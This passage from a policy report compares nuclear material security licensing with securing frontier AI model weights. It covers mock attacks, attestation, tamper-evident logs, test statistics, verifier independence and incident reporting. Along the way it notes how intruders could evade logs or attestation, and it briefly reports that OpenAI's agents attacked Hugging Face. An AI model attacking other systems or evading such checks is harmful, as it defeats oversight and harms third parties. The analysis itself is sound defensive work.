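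The security requirements are in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Part 73 covers guards, barriers, staff screening and computer security, and Part 74 covers the record-keeping meant to reveal missing material. Applicants must meet these requirements to get a license and can lose it if they later stop meeting them.

### The material, the attacker and the plan

The NRC sorts plutonium and enriched uranium into three categories by their usefulness for weapons and applies the strictest rules to Category I (NRC, *Categories of special nuclear material*). *Appendix M to Part 110*, in CustomsMobile's copy of the NRC's export and import rules, sorts plutonium by weight, with 2 kilograms or more in Category I, between 500 grams and 2 kilograms in Category II, and 500 grams or less in Category III.

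A company may hold several materials at once, so Part 73 combines them in a formula, which FindLaw reproduces:

grams = uranium-235 + 2.5 × (uranium-233 + plutonium).

A total of 5,000 or more is a "formula quantity" and puts the company in Category I. Uranium-235 counts only if the uranium is enriched to at least 20 percent, and each gram of plutonium counts as 2.5. A company with 3,000 grams of qualifying uranium-235 and 1,000 grams of plutonium has a total of 5,500, so it falls in Category I even though neither material would put it there alone.

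eCFR's *Purpose and scope* describes the attacker in two design basis threats, one for sabotage and one for theft. In both, the attackers are trained, willing to die, and armed with automatic weapons and explosives. They have help from an insider and may also use cyberattacks and vehicle bombs on land or water. Power plants must be able to defeat the sabotage threat, and Category I fuel plants must be able to defeat both. The NRC keeps the number of attackers secret.

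The NRC can tighten security requirements faster by order than by general rule. In April 2003, after the attacks of September 2001, it ordered existing licensees to defend against tougher threats. Its 2007 rule, *Design Basis Threat*, made similar requirements generally applicable.

The applicant then writes a security plan for its site, covering physical protection, guard training, emergency response and computer security. Once the NRC approves the plan, the licensee must follow it. The licensee may change the plan without permission only if the plan remains at least as effective, and must report the change afterward.

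The NRC now wants to leave more decisions to these plans. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a rule proposed in June, would drop the minimum of ten armed responders at each power plant and let plants rely partly on the police. A plant would need the NRC's approval before relying on outside responders alone. The rule would also replace the goal of "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance", which the Commission has considered equivalent since 2016. The NRC estimates that the rule would save a net $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years. A May schedule from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) listed January 11, 2027, as the publication date of the final rule.

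Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, objects most strongly to a proposed change in what counts as a security failure. Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. Plants must currently prevent significant damage to the reactor core, but the proposal would require them only to keep radiation releases below set doses. He says attackers could then cause a meltdown as severe as the one at Three Mile Island in 1979 without the NRC counting it as sabotage. The NRC, however, expects existing plants to comply by continuing to prevent core damage. An AI license could create a similar gap if it defined failure as harm from a stolen model rather than the theft itself, because the harm might come years later.

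### Finding missing material

A licensee keeps a running record of its material and periodically measures what it actually has. The gap is the inventory difference:

inventory difference = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock.

If a plant starts with 100 kilograms, receives 40 and ships 38, its books show 102 kilograms. If it measures 101.7, either 0.3 kilograms are missing, its instruments are slightly off, or some material is stuck in the pipes. Category I plants must take a full inventory at least every six months. They must also test each production step often enough to catch a sudden large loss within days.

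Accounting for nuclear material can reveal a loss without showing its cause. In the mid-1960s, a fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, could not account for roughly 100 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The discrepancy led to an investigation, but investigators never established whether anyone had stolen the uranium.

### Mock attacks

In 2005, Congress required the NRC to conduct force-on-force exercises, in which a team stages a mock attack on the site, at least once every three years. NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes the 2025 exercises. Inspectors walked the site and rehearsed attacks on a model of it. With advice from US special operations troops, they then designed attacks on the weak points they had found. The mock attackers and the guards used electronic equipment to simulate gunfire, while a second guard force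 protected the plant against any real attack.

At a power plant, the attackers win if they reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. At a Category I fuel plant, they can also win by stealing material.

| Result | What happened | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards carried out their protective strategy successfully | 30 |
| Marginal | The attackers "destroyed" some of the equipment they needed, but not all of it | 1 |
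| Ineffective | The guards did not carry out the strategy effectively | 2 |
| Indeterminate | An anomaly made the result unreliable | 0 |

Plants used to do much worse. By 1998, according to Lyman, the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and the attackers had won at 27, even though the owners had strengthened their security beforehand. He says about 5 to 10 percent of plants still fail each year. The NRC counted eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025, about one a year. Repeated testing probably helped, but the program also changed, so the failure rates are not strictly comparable.

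Both sides criticize the realism of the exercises. The NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) says that simulations and time-outs can skew the results and that some tactics, such as entering through narrow unguarded openings, are hard to simulate fairly. The agency's staff plans to use an industry-developed scoring system that would limit how much of the design basis threat one scenario can include, so that a private guard force could reasonably be expected to cope. A series of scenarios could still cover every element of the threat, but not the worst combinations. The guards also have some warning of a mock attack, because the plant must arrange for a second force.

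The exercises are about to become less independent. In April 2026, NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) approved giving licensees a larger role in writing the scenarios and describing results in a new way that emphasizes learning. Under the staff's proposal, an ineffective exercise would no longer count as a violation in itself, and the annual report would stop giving formal outcomes. After the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, the NRC plans only to observe a single exercise that the plant runs itself.

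Lyman calls the last change legally dubious. The law requires the NRC itself to conduct the evaluations and to limit conflicts of interest, and a plant that runs its own test can choose attackers and scenarios it expects to beat. The NRC answers that it keeps the authority to review and approve scenarios under the revised process. That authority guards against easy scenarios, but it does not ensure that the mock attackers try hard.

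### From a finding to a penalty

The NRC also stations resident inspectors at power plants. They work there every day, so they can see how the plant runs when no exercise is coming. A procedure issued in June 2026 assigns them an annual check of daily security operations, including equipment, staffing and the repair of known faults. The staff paper set aside at least 16 hours a year for this check, plus 64 hours for security specialists from regional offices. The staff expected this and the paper's other proposed changes to reduce security inspections from 287 hours per plant per year to between 149 and 170.

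Lyman says that resident inspectors are already overwhelmed and lack specialized security training. The staff had said the inspectors would need some limited training, but NRC's *Change Notice 26-024* (2026), which issued the procedure, says that no special training is required.

When inspectors find a fault at a power plant, the NRC grades it green, white, yellow or red, from very low to high significance. The plant has to correct a green finding but usually faces no further action. More serious findings bring extra inspections and can lead to an order to shut down. A separate process covers violations that are deliberate, cause actual harm or obstruct the NRC's oversight, as well as all violations at Category I fuel plants. Under this process, the NRC assigns each violation one of four severity levels. It can issue a notice of violation, impose a fine, or modify, suspend or revoke the license.

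In 2025, the NRC carried out 162 security inspections and made 64 findings, two of which led to escalated enforcement. Since 2018, every mock attack in which a plant's defense was judged ineffective has resulted in a green finding, the least serious grade. The details of serious security findings are secret, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the grades are too lenient.

Computer security accounted for 41 of the 61 findings at power plants, a much larger share than in defense contracting. This may be partly because the NRC sends specialists to look for such faults. The NRC expects the number to fall as the plants' fairly new computer security programs mature.

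### The intrusion at Y-12

The Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stores highly enriched uranium for US nuclear weapons. It belongs to the Energy Department, so the NRC does not license it, but it has relied on the same kinds of protection as NRC-licensed sites: a defined threat to plan against, armed guards, alarms, cameras and mock attacks. Its main uranium storehouse opened in 2010 and cost about $549 million.

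On July 28, 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences and reached the wall of the storehouse. They painted slogans, splashed blood and hammered on the building. The department's inspector general found that an important camera had been broken for about six months and that false alarms were common. Guards inside heard the hammering but assumed it was maintenance work. The first officer to reach the activists did not promptly secure them.

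The activists got no uranium, and the storehouse walls would have taken much longer to breach than the fences. But the officials overseeing the site had accepted long-standing equipment faults because the contractors had promised extra patrols and reported good performance. An inspector with a checklist could have marked the fences, sensors and guards as present, but the alarms had become so unreliable that guards did not treat an alarm as a likely sign of intrusion.

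Before a mock attack at Y-12 in 2003, guards had seen computer simulations of the scenarios, according to the inspector general. After the 2012 intrusion, the inspector general found that a security knowledge test had circulated at the site before inspectors could give it. Both incidents support Lyman's concern about letting licensees run their own exercises.

An AI developer can fail in the same ways. A team that receives hundreds of false alerts a day may ignore the one caused by a real theft, and a temporary exemption from a transfer limit may last for months. A license could set a deadline for repairing each control and require the developer to stop using the affected system if it misses the deadline.

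### What carries over to model weights

The legal structure carries over best to AI licensing. A license can require a developer to secure its own property, the developer can write the security plan for its own systems, and the agency can make that plan binding. The rule on changes is especially useful for a company that alters its software every day, because only changes that weakened protection would need approval.

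A nuclear power plant that closes for good must keep guarding its spent fuel, under rules suited to the lower risk. Similarly, a storage-only license could require a developer that lost permission to train or sell models to keep protecting the model weights it still holds.

Graded security rules would work for AI models only if the grades were based on capability instead of quantity. The quantity of plutonium matters because a thief who has a tenth of what a bomb needs may steal the rest later. Ten copies of a model are no more capable than one, although they give the defender more places to guard. An AI agency would also have to revise its capability threshold as freely available models improved, whereas the kilogram thresholds for nuclear material stay valid because the physics of a bomb does not change.

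Accounting is the part that fails most clearly. Suppose a developer's register lists 12 authorized copies of a model. A thief makes a thirteenth and takes it away. An auditor then finds all 12 copies in place:

inventory difference = 12 − 12 = 0.

A register is still worth keeping because it would reveal a missing drive or a forgotten copy on a company server. To detect the theft itself, the developer has to monitor the data leaving its systems. This is more like the radiation detectors at a nuclear plant's gates than the plant's records of its nuclear material.

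Nuclear material is also scarcer than model weights because it cannot be copied. A thief could carry the plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb, which weighed about 6 kilograms and was roughly the size of a softball. But the thief could not make more of it, and the police could end the danger by recovering it. Recovering a drive of stolen weights does little if the thief has already copied them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that any one country's restrictions are unlikely to contain models that anyone can download, because they are so easy to copy. The same would be true of stolen weights once a thief published them.

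The chips needed to run a stolen model are scarce. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the nuclear-related goods under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Chip controls might therefore limit what some thieves can do with the weights, though not what a state that already has a large data center can do.

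Because recovery is not an option, the defender has to stop the theft before it is complete. Nuclear sites are designed so that, once an alarm sounds, barriers delay the intruders for longer than the guards need to arrive:

remaining time to finish the theft > time to respond.

The same rule works for weights. At 1 megabit per second, copying the one-terabyte model in the earlier example takes 93 days. A team that notices and cuts the connection on the tenth day has lost about 11 percent of the file. At 1 gigabit per second, the copy takes 2.2 hours, so a team that needs three hours to respond is too late even if the alarm sounds immediately. A license could require the developer to measure its response time in unannounced tests and set its transfer limits low enough that copying the weights would take longer than that.

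Mock attacks may work better on computer networks than on power plants. Testers can use real hacking techniques on the real system, whereas exercises at power plants have to simulate gunfire. Testers can also repeat an attack after the developer fixes the weakness. They still have to avoid damaging the service. The agency should choose the testers and the targets. Resident inspectors would also be practical, since there are only a few frontier developers, but they would need to be able to read logs and configurations as well as inspect buildings.

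The design basis threat is harder to transfer to AI because it leaves stronger attackers to the government. Since 1967, NRC rules have exempted reactor operators from protecting against attacks by "an enemy of the United States", including a foreign government. The armed forces, the FBI and the threat of retaliation are supposed to deal with those attacks. An armed assault on a reactor would be rare and obvious, so the government would know when to act.

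Foreign intelligence services are among the most likely to steal frontier weights, and they would try to do so unnoticed. The NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA can warn and advise a developer, and the FBI can investigate a theft, but no US agency defends private AI networks against spies as the military defends the country against armed attack. A license that copied the reactor exemption would not require developers to protect against the attackers best able to use a stolen model. Without any exemption, a company would have to defeat the kind of operations that, according to RAND, have succeeded against US intelligence agencies.

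A statute could instead make the developer responsible for stopping attackers up to a stated level of capability, and require a named agency to help against stronger ones by sharing intelligence, searching the developer's network for intruders and testing its defenses. The agency would need to be monitoring before an attack began, and the developer would have to give it access to its systems, including some that hold customers' data. The statute would therefore need to limit what officials could collect and keep.

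## How an agency would verify compliance

A licensing agency has to judge whether a developer's security would stop a thief who may not have tried yet. Defense contractors have inflated the security scores they reported, so the agency cannot rely on a developer's word alone. It needs several kinds of evidence, from sources that no single dishonest or careless person controls.

### One application from plan to re-inspection

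Suppose the developer of model X, from the earlier example, applies for a license that requires SL3. The developer keeps the weights in two of its own data centers and a third rented from a cloud company.

| Step | Evidence produced | Who could falsify it | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security plan | Signed list of copies, sites, people with access and defenses | Managers who write it | Whether the defenses exist |
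| Document review | Configurations, access lists, contracts, invoices | Staff who select the files | Whether people follow the procedures |
| Site inspection | Inspectors' notes and checks of sampled servers | Staff who fix things just before the visit | How the site runs on other days |
| Interviews | Separate accounts of the same procedure | Employees who lie or whom managers have coached | Flaws that nobody at the company knows about |
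| Technical tests | Measured transfer limits, alarm times and response times | Engineers who steer testers to the best-kept systems | Routes that nobody thought to test |
| Mock attack | Record of every attempt | A company that picks weak testers or hides earlier defeats | What better attackers could do |
| Decision | Written findings and license terms | Officials under political or commercial pressure | Whether security will last |
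| Continuous checks | Signed reports from chips, and logs | An intruder or administrator who controls the source of the data | Actions that no system recorded |
| Re-inspection after a change | New tests of the changed parts | Engineers who label a major change as minor | Faults in changes that nobody reported |

An omission from the plan does the most damage, because inspectors use the plan to decide where to look. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared activities are as described and checking that there are no undeclared ones. The paper is about large computing facilities and treaties between states, but model weights pose the same two problems. An inspector can test the three sites that X's developer lists, but needs records written by someone else to find an unlisted fourth.

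In this example, the agency finds the fourth site through the cloud company's invoices, which list a monthly charge for 40 terabytes of storage in another state. An engineer set up emergency backups there two years ago. Nobody meant to deceive the agency, since the person who wrote the plan did not know about the backups. Supplier records are useful because the developer would need an outside accomplice to falsify them.

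At the sites, inspectors cannot examine every server by hand. Suppose 2,000 servers hold parts of X, and 5 percent of them have no working transfer limit. A random sample of 60 will include at least one faulty server with a probability of

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 percent.

But if only three of the 2,000 servers are faulty, the chance of finding one falls to about 9 percent, and a thief needs only one. Sampling can reveal widespread neglect but is likely to miss an isolated fault. The agency should therefore require an automated report on every server and use the sample to check whether the report is accurate.

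Interviews can uncover what the documents leave out. An inspector might ask five administrators separately how they would restore a backup at 3 a.m. if the second approver did not answer the phone. If two of them describe a way around the approval, the company is not following the procedure in its plan. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect interviews and whistleblower programs to work well for many kinds of claims. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because the result depends on how well any accomplices can lie. Interviews should work better at a careless company, where most employees have nothing to hide, than against a small group that is deliberately concealing something.

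Interviews with employees might have revealed a dispute over security at OpenAI that an inspector who read only the company's testing policy would probably have missed. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball recounts a *New York Times* report that employees' concerns about cybersecurity went unheeded months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to company emails seen by the newspaper, executives had pressed for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks.

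Testers then check the technical defenses directly by trying to send out a dummy file as large as the weights, export a checkpoint with only one approval, and restore a backup to an unapproved machine. Suppose the alarm sounds 40 minutes into the dummy transfer and the security team cuts the connection 80 minutes later. If outbound traffic is limited to 1 gigabit per second, 90 percent of a one-terabyte file would have been sent by then, so the developer would have to lower the limit or respond faster.

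After a mock attack, the agency might license the three declared sites on the condition that the developer deletes the fourth copy and repeats the transfer test within 30 days. It should publish as much of its reasoning as it safely can, so that Congress and the courts can notice if officials have softened the findings.

### The arithmetic of a passed test

The earlier calculation for five failed red-team attacks follows a general rule. If each attempt has a probability p of success, then n independent attempts will all fail with a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would be only 5 percent likely:

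(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

If n independent attempts to breach a system all fail, the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 30 failures in a row, the success rate could still be about 10 percent, which is high for a target that attracts repeated attempts. Getting the bound down to 1 percent takes about 300 failures in a row.

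The bound applies only to attackers who are no better than the testers. Suppose a foreign intelligence service knows of a flaw in the software that guards the weights, and the testers do not. The testers could fail 3,000 times and the intelligence service would still succeed on its first attempt. More tests by the same people would tighten the bound on their own chances of success, but the risk from the intelligence service would remain unknown.

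The attempts must also be independent. If one team tries the same trick 30 times, that is closer to one attempt than to 30. The agency also needs to know about every test, including those the company lost. If each attack has a 5 percent chance of success, all 30 attempts in a series would fail about 21 percent of the time. A company that paid for five separate series would then have about a 70 percent chance of getting at least one with no successful attacks to show the agency. Requiring companies to register each series before it begins would prevent them from hiding the others. After a successful attack and a repair, the count should restart from zero.

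Realistic test attacks are expensive. RAND's SL3 attacker is a group of ten professionals working for several months. If each attempt took them three months, 30 attempts against one developer would occupy 75 people for a year. The agency can get more information for its money by giving testers a head start, such as an engineer's password or control of one inference server. This skips the slow first stage of the attack. It also simulates the effect of an unknown flaw, because the testers start with access that a better attacker might have gained by exploiting one.

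Tests that give attackers a head start measure one layer of defense at a time. Suppose 30 attempts fail to break the outer layer and another 30, starting inside it, fail to break the inner one. Each result gives an upper bound of about 10 percent on a thief's chance of breaking that layer. The agency can multiply the two bounds, for a combined chance of at most 1 percent, only if the layers fail for unrelated reasons. If one administrator controls both layers, or both run the same faulty software, the true chance could be much higher.

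### Attestation and logs as evidence

Inspections and mock attacks describe the system at the time of the visit. Attestation could provide evidence about a server's hardware and software every few minutes. It works in three steps:

1. The agency's verification program sends the server a new random number.
2. A security chip in the server combines that number with fingerprints of the software that the server has loaded since it started up. It signs the result with a private key stored inside the chip.
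3. The program checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and the fingerprints against a list of approved software.

The random number prevents an intruder from replaying an earlier valid answer. If somebody adds a copying tool at start-up, the fingerprint changes and the check fails. But an approved program passes the check even if it has an undiscovered flaw, and an intruder who exploits that flaw after start-up may leave the fingerprints unchanged.

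The agency can find out where the weights are in use by combining attestation with encryption. A key server gives the decryption key only to machines that pass attestation and records each release, which produces a list of every machine that has been able to decrypt the weights. The list is complete only if all copies have stayed encrypted outside those machines, so it would not reveal an unencrypted copy that an employee made before the system was in place.

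Attestation identifies a chip but not the building it is in. Scher and Thiergart describe locating a chip by measuring how quickly it replies to servers in known places. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond must be within 100 kilometers of the server. An attacker who extracted the chip's private key could reply from somewhere else, which they consider the main security problem. For an agency with the right to enter data centers, counting and sealing the machines is simpler.

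A tamper-evident log protects the record of what people and machines have done. Each entry receives a fingerprint that also depends on the entry before it:

fingerprintₙ = H(fingerprintₙ₋₁, entryₙ),

where H is a function that turns any data into a short code, and finding different data with the same code is practically impossible. The developer sends the latest fingerprint to the agency every hour. If an administrator later deletes the record of a weight transfer, every fingerprint after it changes and no longer matches the agency's copies. The agency can detect the change without holding the log itself, which would be useful to a thief. An inspector can then ask to see the entries for a few random days and recompute the codes.

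The log proves only that nobody changed an entry after the agency received the fingerprint covering it. An intruder who controls the server can still write false entries, block real ones, or edit the last hour's entries before the server sends the next fingerprint. The agency should therefore compare logs from different systems. At least one record is wrong if, for example, the server's log shows no large transfer but a separate device on the outgoing cable counted 500 gigabytes.

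Baker and colleagues place such devices among six possible layers of verification. Three are technical: features built into chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. Some versions of the traffic readers and sensors could be added to existing data centers, whereas insecure chips might need replacing. The team drew on 18 expert interviews and found a plausible solution to every obstacle it identified, but many of the technologies did not exist yet or had not been tested by serious attacks. It expected cheats to find ways around the technical layers until more research was done, but thought the human layers could provide some assurance with little preparation.

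Commercial chips can already produce attestations, and ordinary software can build tamper-evident logs, but both remain weak against a very capable attacker. Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that existing AI chips could withstand well-resourced states, and the SL5 draft found similar gaps in 2026. In both studies of verification, the concern is a government that wants to cheat. A US developer is usually less able than a foreign government to forge a chip's attestations, but it may have to stop a foreign government that has taken over the server to steal the weights. Attestation is therefore useful evidence of compliance at SL3 and much weaker evidence at SL4 and SL5.

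Scher and Thiergart argue that more access can often substitute for immature technology. A license could therefore require fewer visits as a developer installs hardware the agency has tested.

### Four kinds of verifier

Somebody has to run these checks, and the choice affects both how much they find and whether the agency hears about it.

| Verifier | Example | Main advantage | Main threat to independence |
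|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting agency staff | NRC inspectors | Legal powers and one standard for all developers | Hopes of a later job at a developer |
| Embedded government examiners | SAFE AI Act draft | Knowledge of daily practice | Sympathy for the people they work beside |
| Licensed private verifiers | FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts | Freedom to pay market salaries | Need for repeat business |
| Intelligence agency | NSA | Knowledge of how states attack | Its own interest in the models and in secret flaws |

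The SAFE AI Act draft would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models. One of its sponsors, Representative Celeste Maloy, called this kind of oversight "an outside set of eyes" in a release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. A November policy proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would go further on theft by giving federal examiners full access to facilities and models to test whether the safeguards protect each model from theft as well as misuse. The proposal cites bank supervisors, nuclear inspectors and the Pentagon staff who work inside weapons factories as precedents.

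Banking also shows how close supervision can fail. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. They had already found many of the bank's problems, so more access alone would not have been enough. An AI licensing agency could reduce this risk by attaching automatic deadlines and penalties to its findings and by rotating examiners between developers.

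The FRONTIER Act would leave most compliance checks to licensed private verifiers. Under the July text, since revised, a verifier could see unredacted materials and records at any time, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to notify the Commerce Secretary. A separate independent auditor would check every year whether the developer was following its published framework. These powers are well suited to reviewing documents, but a security condition would also need an explicit right to attack the developer's systems, since records cannot show what an intruder could do.

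A verifier that depends on the developer for its income has a reason to be lenient. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft bill, circulated in Congress by Anthropic, that would let developers pay their evaluators as long as payment does not depend on the results. Anthropic has since said it will revise the draft, after safety advocates objected that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). The payment rule would bar a developer from paying for a favorable result, but the developer could still replace a strict evaluator with a more lenient one the next year.

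An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a better arrangement. Factories there ordinarily chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In a 2013 study, Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to assign auditors to some factories at random, pay the auditors from a central fund and repeat a sample of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution. Measuring smoke is easier than judging a network's security, so an AI agency could not count on the same improvement. But it could copy the method by charging developers a fee, choosing the verifier itself and having a second team repeat some of the tests.

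The July text of the FRONTIER Act has lighter safeguards. It would prohibit verifiers from making material misrepresentations and require GAO to report to Congress every year on verifiers' independence from the AI industry. Those reports might show that the industry had captured the verification market, but only after developers had received lenient assessments.

An intelligence agency would be the best-informed attacker for tests at SL4 and above. But it would have conflicts of interest, since it may want to use the models it inspects and sometimes keeps software flaws secret to exploit them. Developers' foreign customers would also have reason to be suspicious, since US officials acknowledged in 1999 that American intelligence had used the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi military. The NSA could instead design attack scenarios and lend testers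 to the licensing agency, which would supervise them and make the decision.

### The auditors due by December 31

Outside audits of frontier developers are about to begin without a licensing law. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page safety accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor, and a committee of independent directors that receives the reports.

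The accord had no dates until the companies met the White House's AI task force on December 3. They then agreed to a schedule, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls |
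| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the accord as saying that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps", which leaves room for a later law.

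The audits appear to cover how models behave, not how well developers protect them from theft. Mascellino's account lists controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from hacking other systems. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* mentions keeping models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways". Neither mentions stolen weights. A network limit that stops a model from reaching outside systems may also stop an intruder from sending the weights out, but an auditor hired to study models might test that limit without checking who can restore a backup of the weights.

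The public may also learn little from the audits. The government finalized its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. No full independent audit of a frontier developer's weight security appears to be public. Several developers hold commercial certificates such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, for which an outside firm checks a company's security controls. These audits mainly reassure business customers about their data, and the company helps decide which systems they cover. They do not test whether a crime syndicate or a foreign state could steal a model. The reviews that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 address that question, but the public knows them only through press accounts.

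The accord would be more useful to a future licensing agency if the six companies asked their auditors to include weight security now. The auditors would gain experience, and the agency would have a first set of findings to compare with its own.

### Too few experts

Developers, banks and intelligence agencies all want to hire the people who can judge a frontier developer's security. The government has struggled to compete for them. Its Tech Force, a program launched in December 2025 to recruit cyber talent, had taken on ten people by late May 2026, according to Defense One (2026).

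An agency would need fairly few experts. If testers start with a foothold inside the network and each attempt takes a team of four about two weeks, making 30 attempts a year against each of five frontier developers would require about 23 full-time testers. Adding two resident examiners per company and specialists in chips, encryption and buildings might bring the agency's technical security staff to 50 to 60. Congress could let the agency pay above the normal government scale and charge the cost to licensees. Even OpenAI has proposed a stronger CAISI, the government's AI testing body, in a blueprint summarized in the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

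AI can make some of the test break-in attempts. The three Hacktron researchers who broke into OpenAI used a rival company's model, so a small government team with good models could plausibly make hundreds of attempts a year. But 300 failed attempts by the same model would not justify a 1 percent bound on the chance that an attempt succeeds, because all of them might miss the same flaw. The agency would need to use different models and keep human testers for methods such as deceiving employees or entering buildings.

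### Systems that change every week

A developer may change its software hundreds of times a week, so the system in use soon differs from the one that passed the mock attack. Sampling the changes would not solve this. If a company makes 400 changes a week and one in 2,000 opens a route to the weights, it makes about ten dangerous changes a year. An inspector who read a random 1 percent of all changes would expect to find about one dangerous change every ten years.

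The agency can instead focus on the parts that every route to the weights must pass through. In a well-designed weight enclave, these are the outgoing connection, the key server, the approval system and the list of approved software. Most weekly changes, such as a new feature in a chat app, do not affect them. The license could require the agency's approval for changes that weaken these parts, just as a nuclear plant needs approval to weaken its security plan. It could also require the technical tests to be repeated automatically after any other change to these parts.

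Inspectors should also return to the site after certain changes, such as a new data center, a new type of chip, a merger or a model that needs a higher security level. Engineers could avoid a visit by labeling a large change as routine, so the agency should read a sample of the changes that the developer called minor. It should draw the sample from changes to the critical parts of the system, because these are far fewer than all the changes labeled minor and a larger share of them matter.

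A developer cannot easily limit the checks in this way if hundreds of loosely connected systems can reach its weights. It would have to simplify its network first or accept much more frequent inspection, which gives it a commercial reason to build the enclave.

### Inspectors as a way in

A spy could recruit anyone who inspects the defenses, and a thief could use the agency's files to find each developer's weaknesses. In January 2024, for example, hackers broke into an online system that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, used to collect security plans and vulnerability assessments from chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had taken any data, but it warned the plants that the hackers might have had access to it.

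The proposals for AI would create similar risks. Examiners with full access to models could become insiders at several companies at once. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, verifiers could also subcontract parts of an assessment, which would spread the information further. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without proper limits could expose sensitive information and concentrate power.

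An agency can do most of its work without holding anything a thief could use to run the model, and none of the inspection steps described here requires it to have a copy of the weights. Inspectors can watch an administrator open a configuration file on the company's screen, and testers can prove they reached the weights by retrieving a harmless marker file stored beside them. The agency can keep cryptographic hashes of logs and leave the logs themselves with the developer.

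The agency needs to keep its findings at least until the developer has fixed the faults. It should store each developer's findings separately on an isolated network and delete technical details that are no longer needed. Its inspectors should meet the same vetting and two-person rules as the employees they check, and private verifiers should have to pass a security inspection before they receive a license. Former inspectors should have to wait before joining a competitor of a company they have examined.

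These measures take time, and developers could use them to obstruct the agency by treating every request as a security risk. The statute should therefore let a developer choose the safest way to show evidence, but not whether to show it. If the two sides cannot agree on a method within a few days, the agency should decide.

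## Reporting thefts and other security incidents

Inspectors are not on site every day, so the agency will usually learn of a theft only if the licensee reports it. A report cannot recover the weights, but it lets the FBI look for the thief while the evidence is fresh and lets other developers fix the same weakness. It also gives likely targets of misuse some warning that someone may be running the model without its safeguards.

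### Existing and proposed duties

A reporting rule has to define which events trigger a report, when it is due, who receives it, what it must contain, who else may see it, what the recipient does next and the penalty for failing to report. The three state laws on frontier AI handle most of this in similar ways. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois act closely tracks the definitions in California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. All three laws call an event that a developer must report a "critical safety incident".

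The table compares the rules as they apply to a theft of weights, or to the nearest equivalent in defense and nuclear work.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty for not reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Unauthorized access to weights, or their modification or exfiltration, that results in death or bodily injury | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation |
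| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Similar, with actual harm | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| SB 315 (Illinois, from January 2027) | Similar, with actual harm | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights, known or reasonably suspected | 5 days from awareness | EU AI Office | Fines under the AI Act |
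| FRONTIER Act (bill, July text) | Unauthorized access to weights, or their modification or exfiltration | 72 hours from facts that support a reasonable belief | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| CIRCIA (critical infrastructure) | Substantial cyber incident, such as a serious loss of confidentiality | 72 hours from reasonable belief, once the final rule applies | CISA | Subpoena, then contempt of court |
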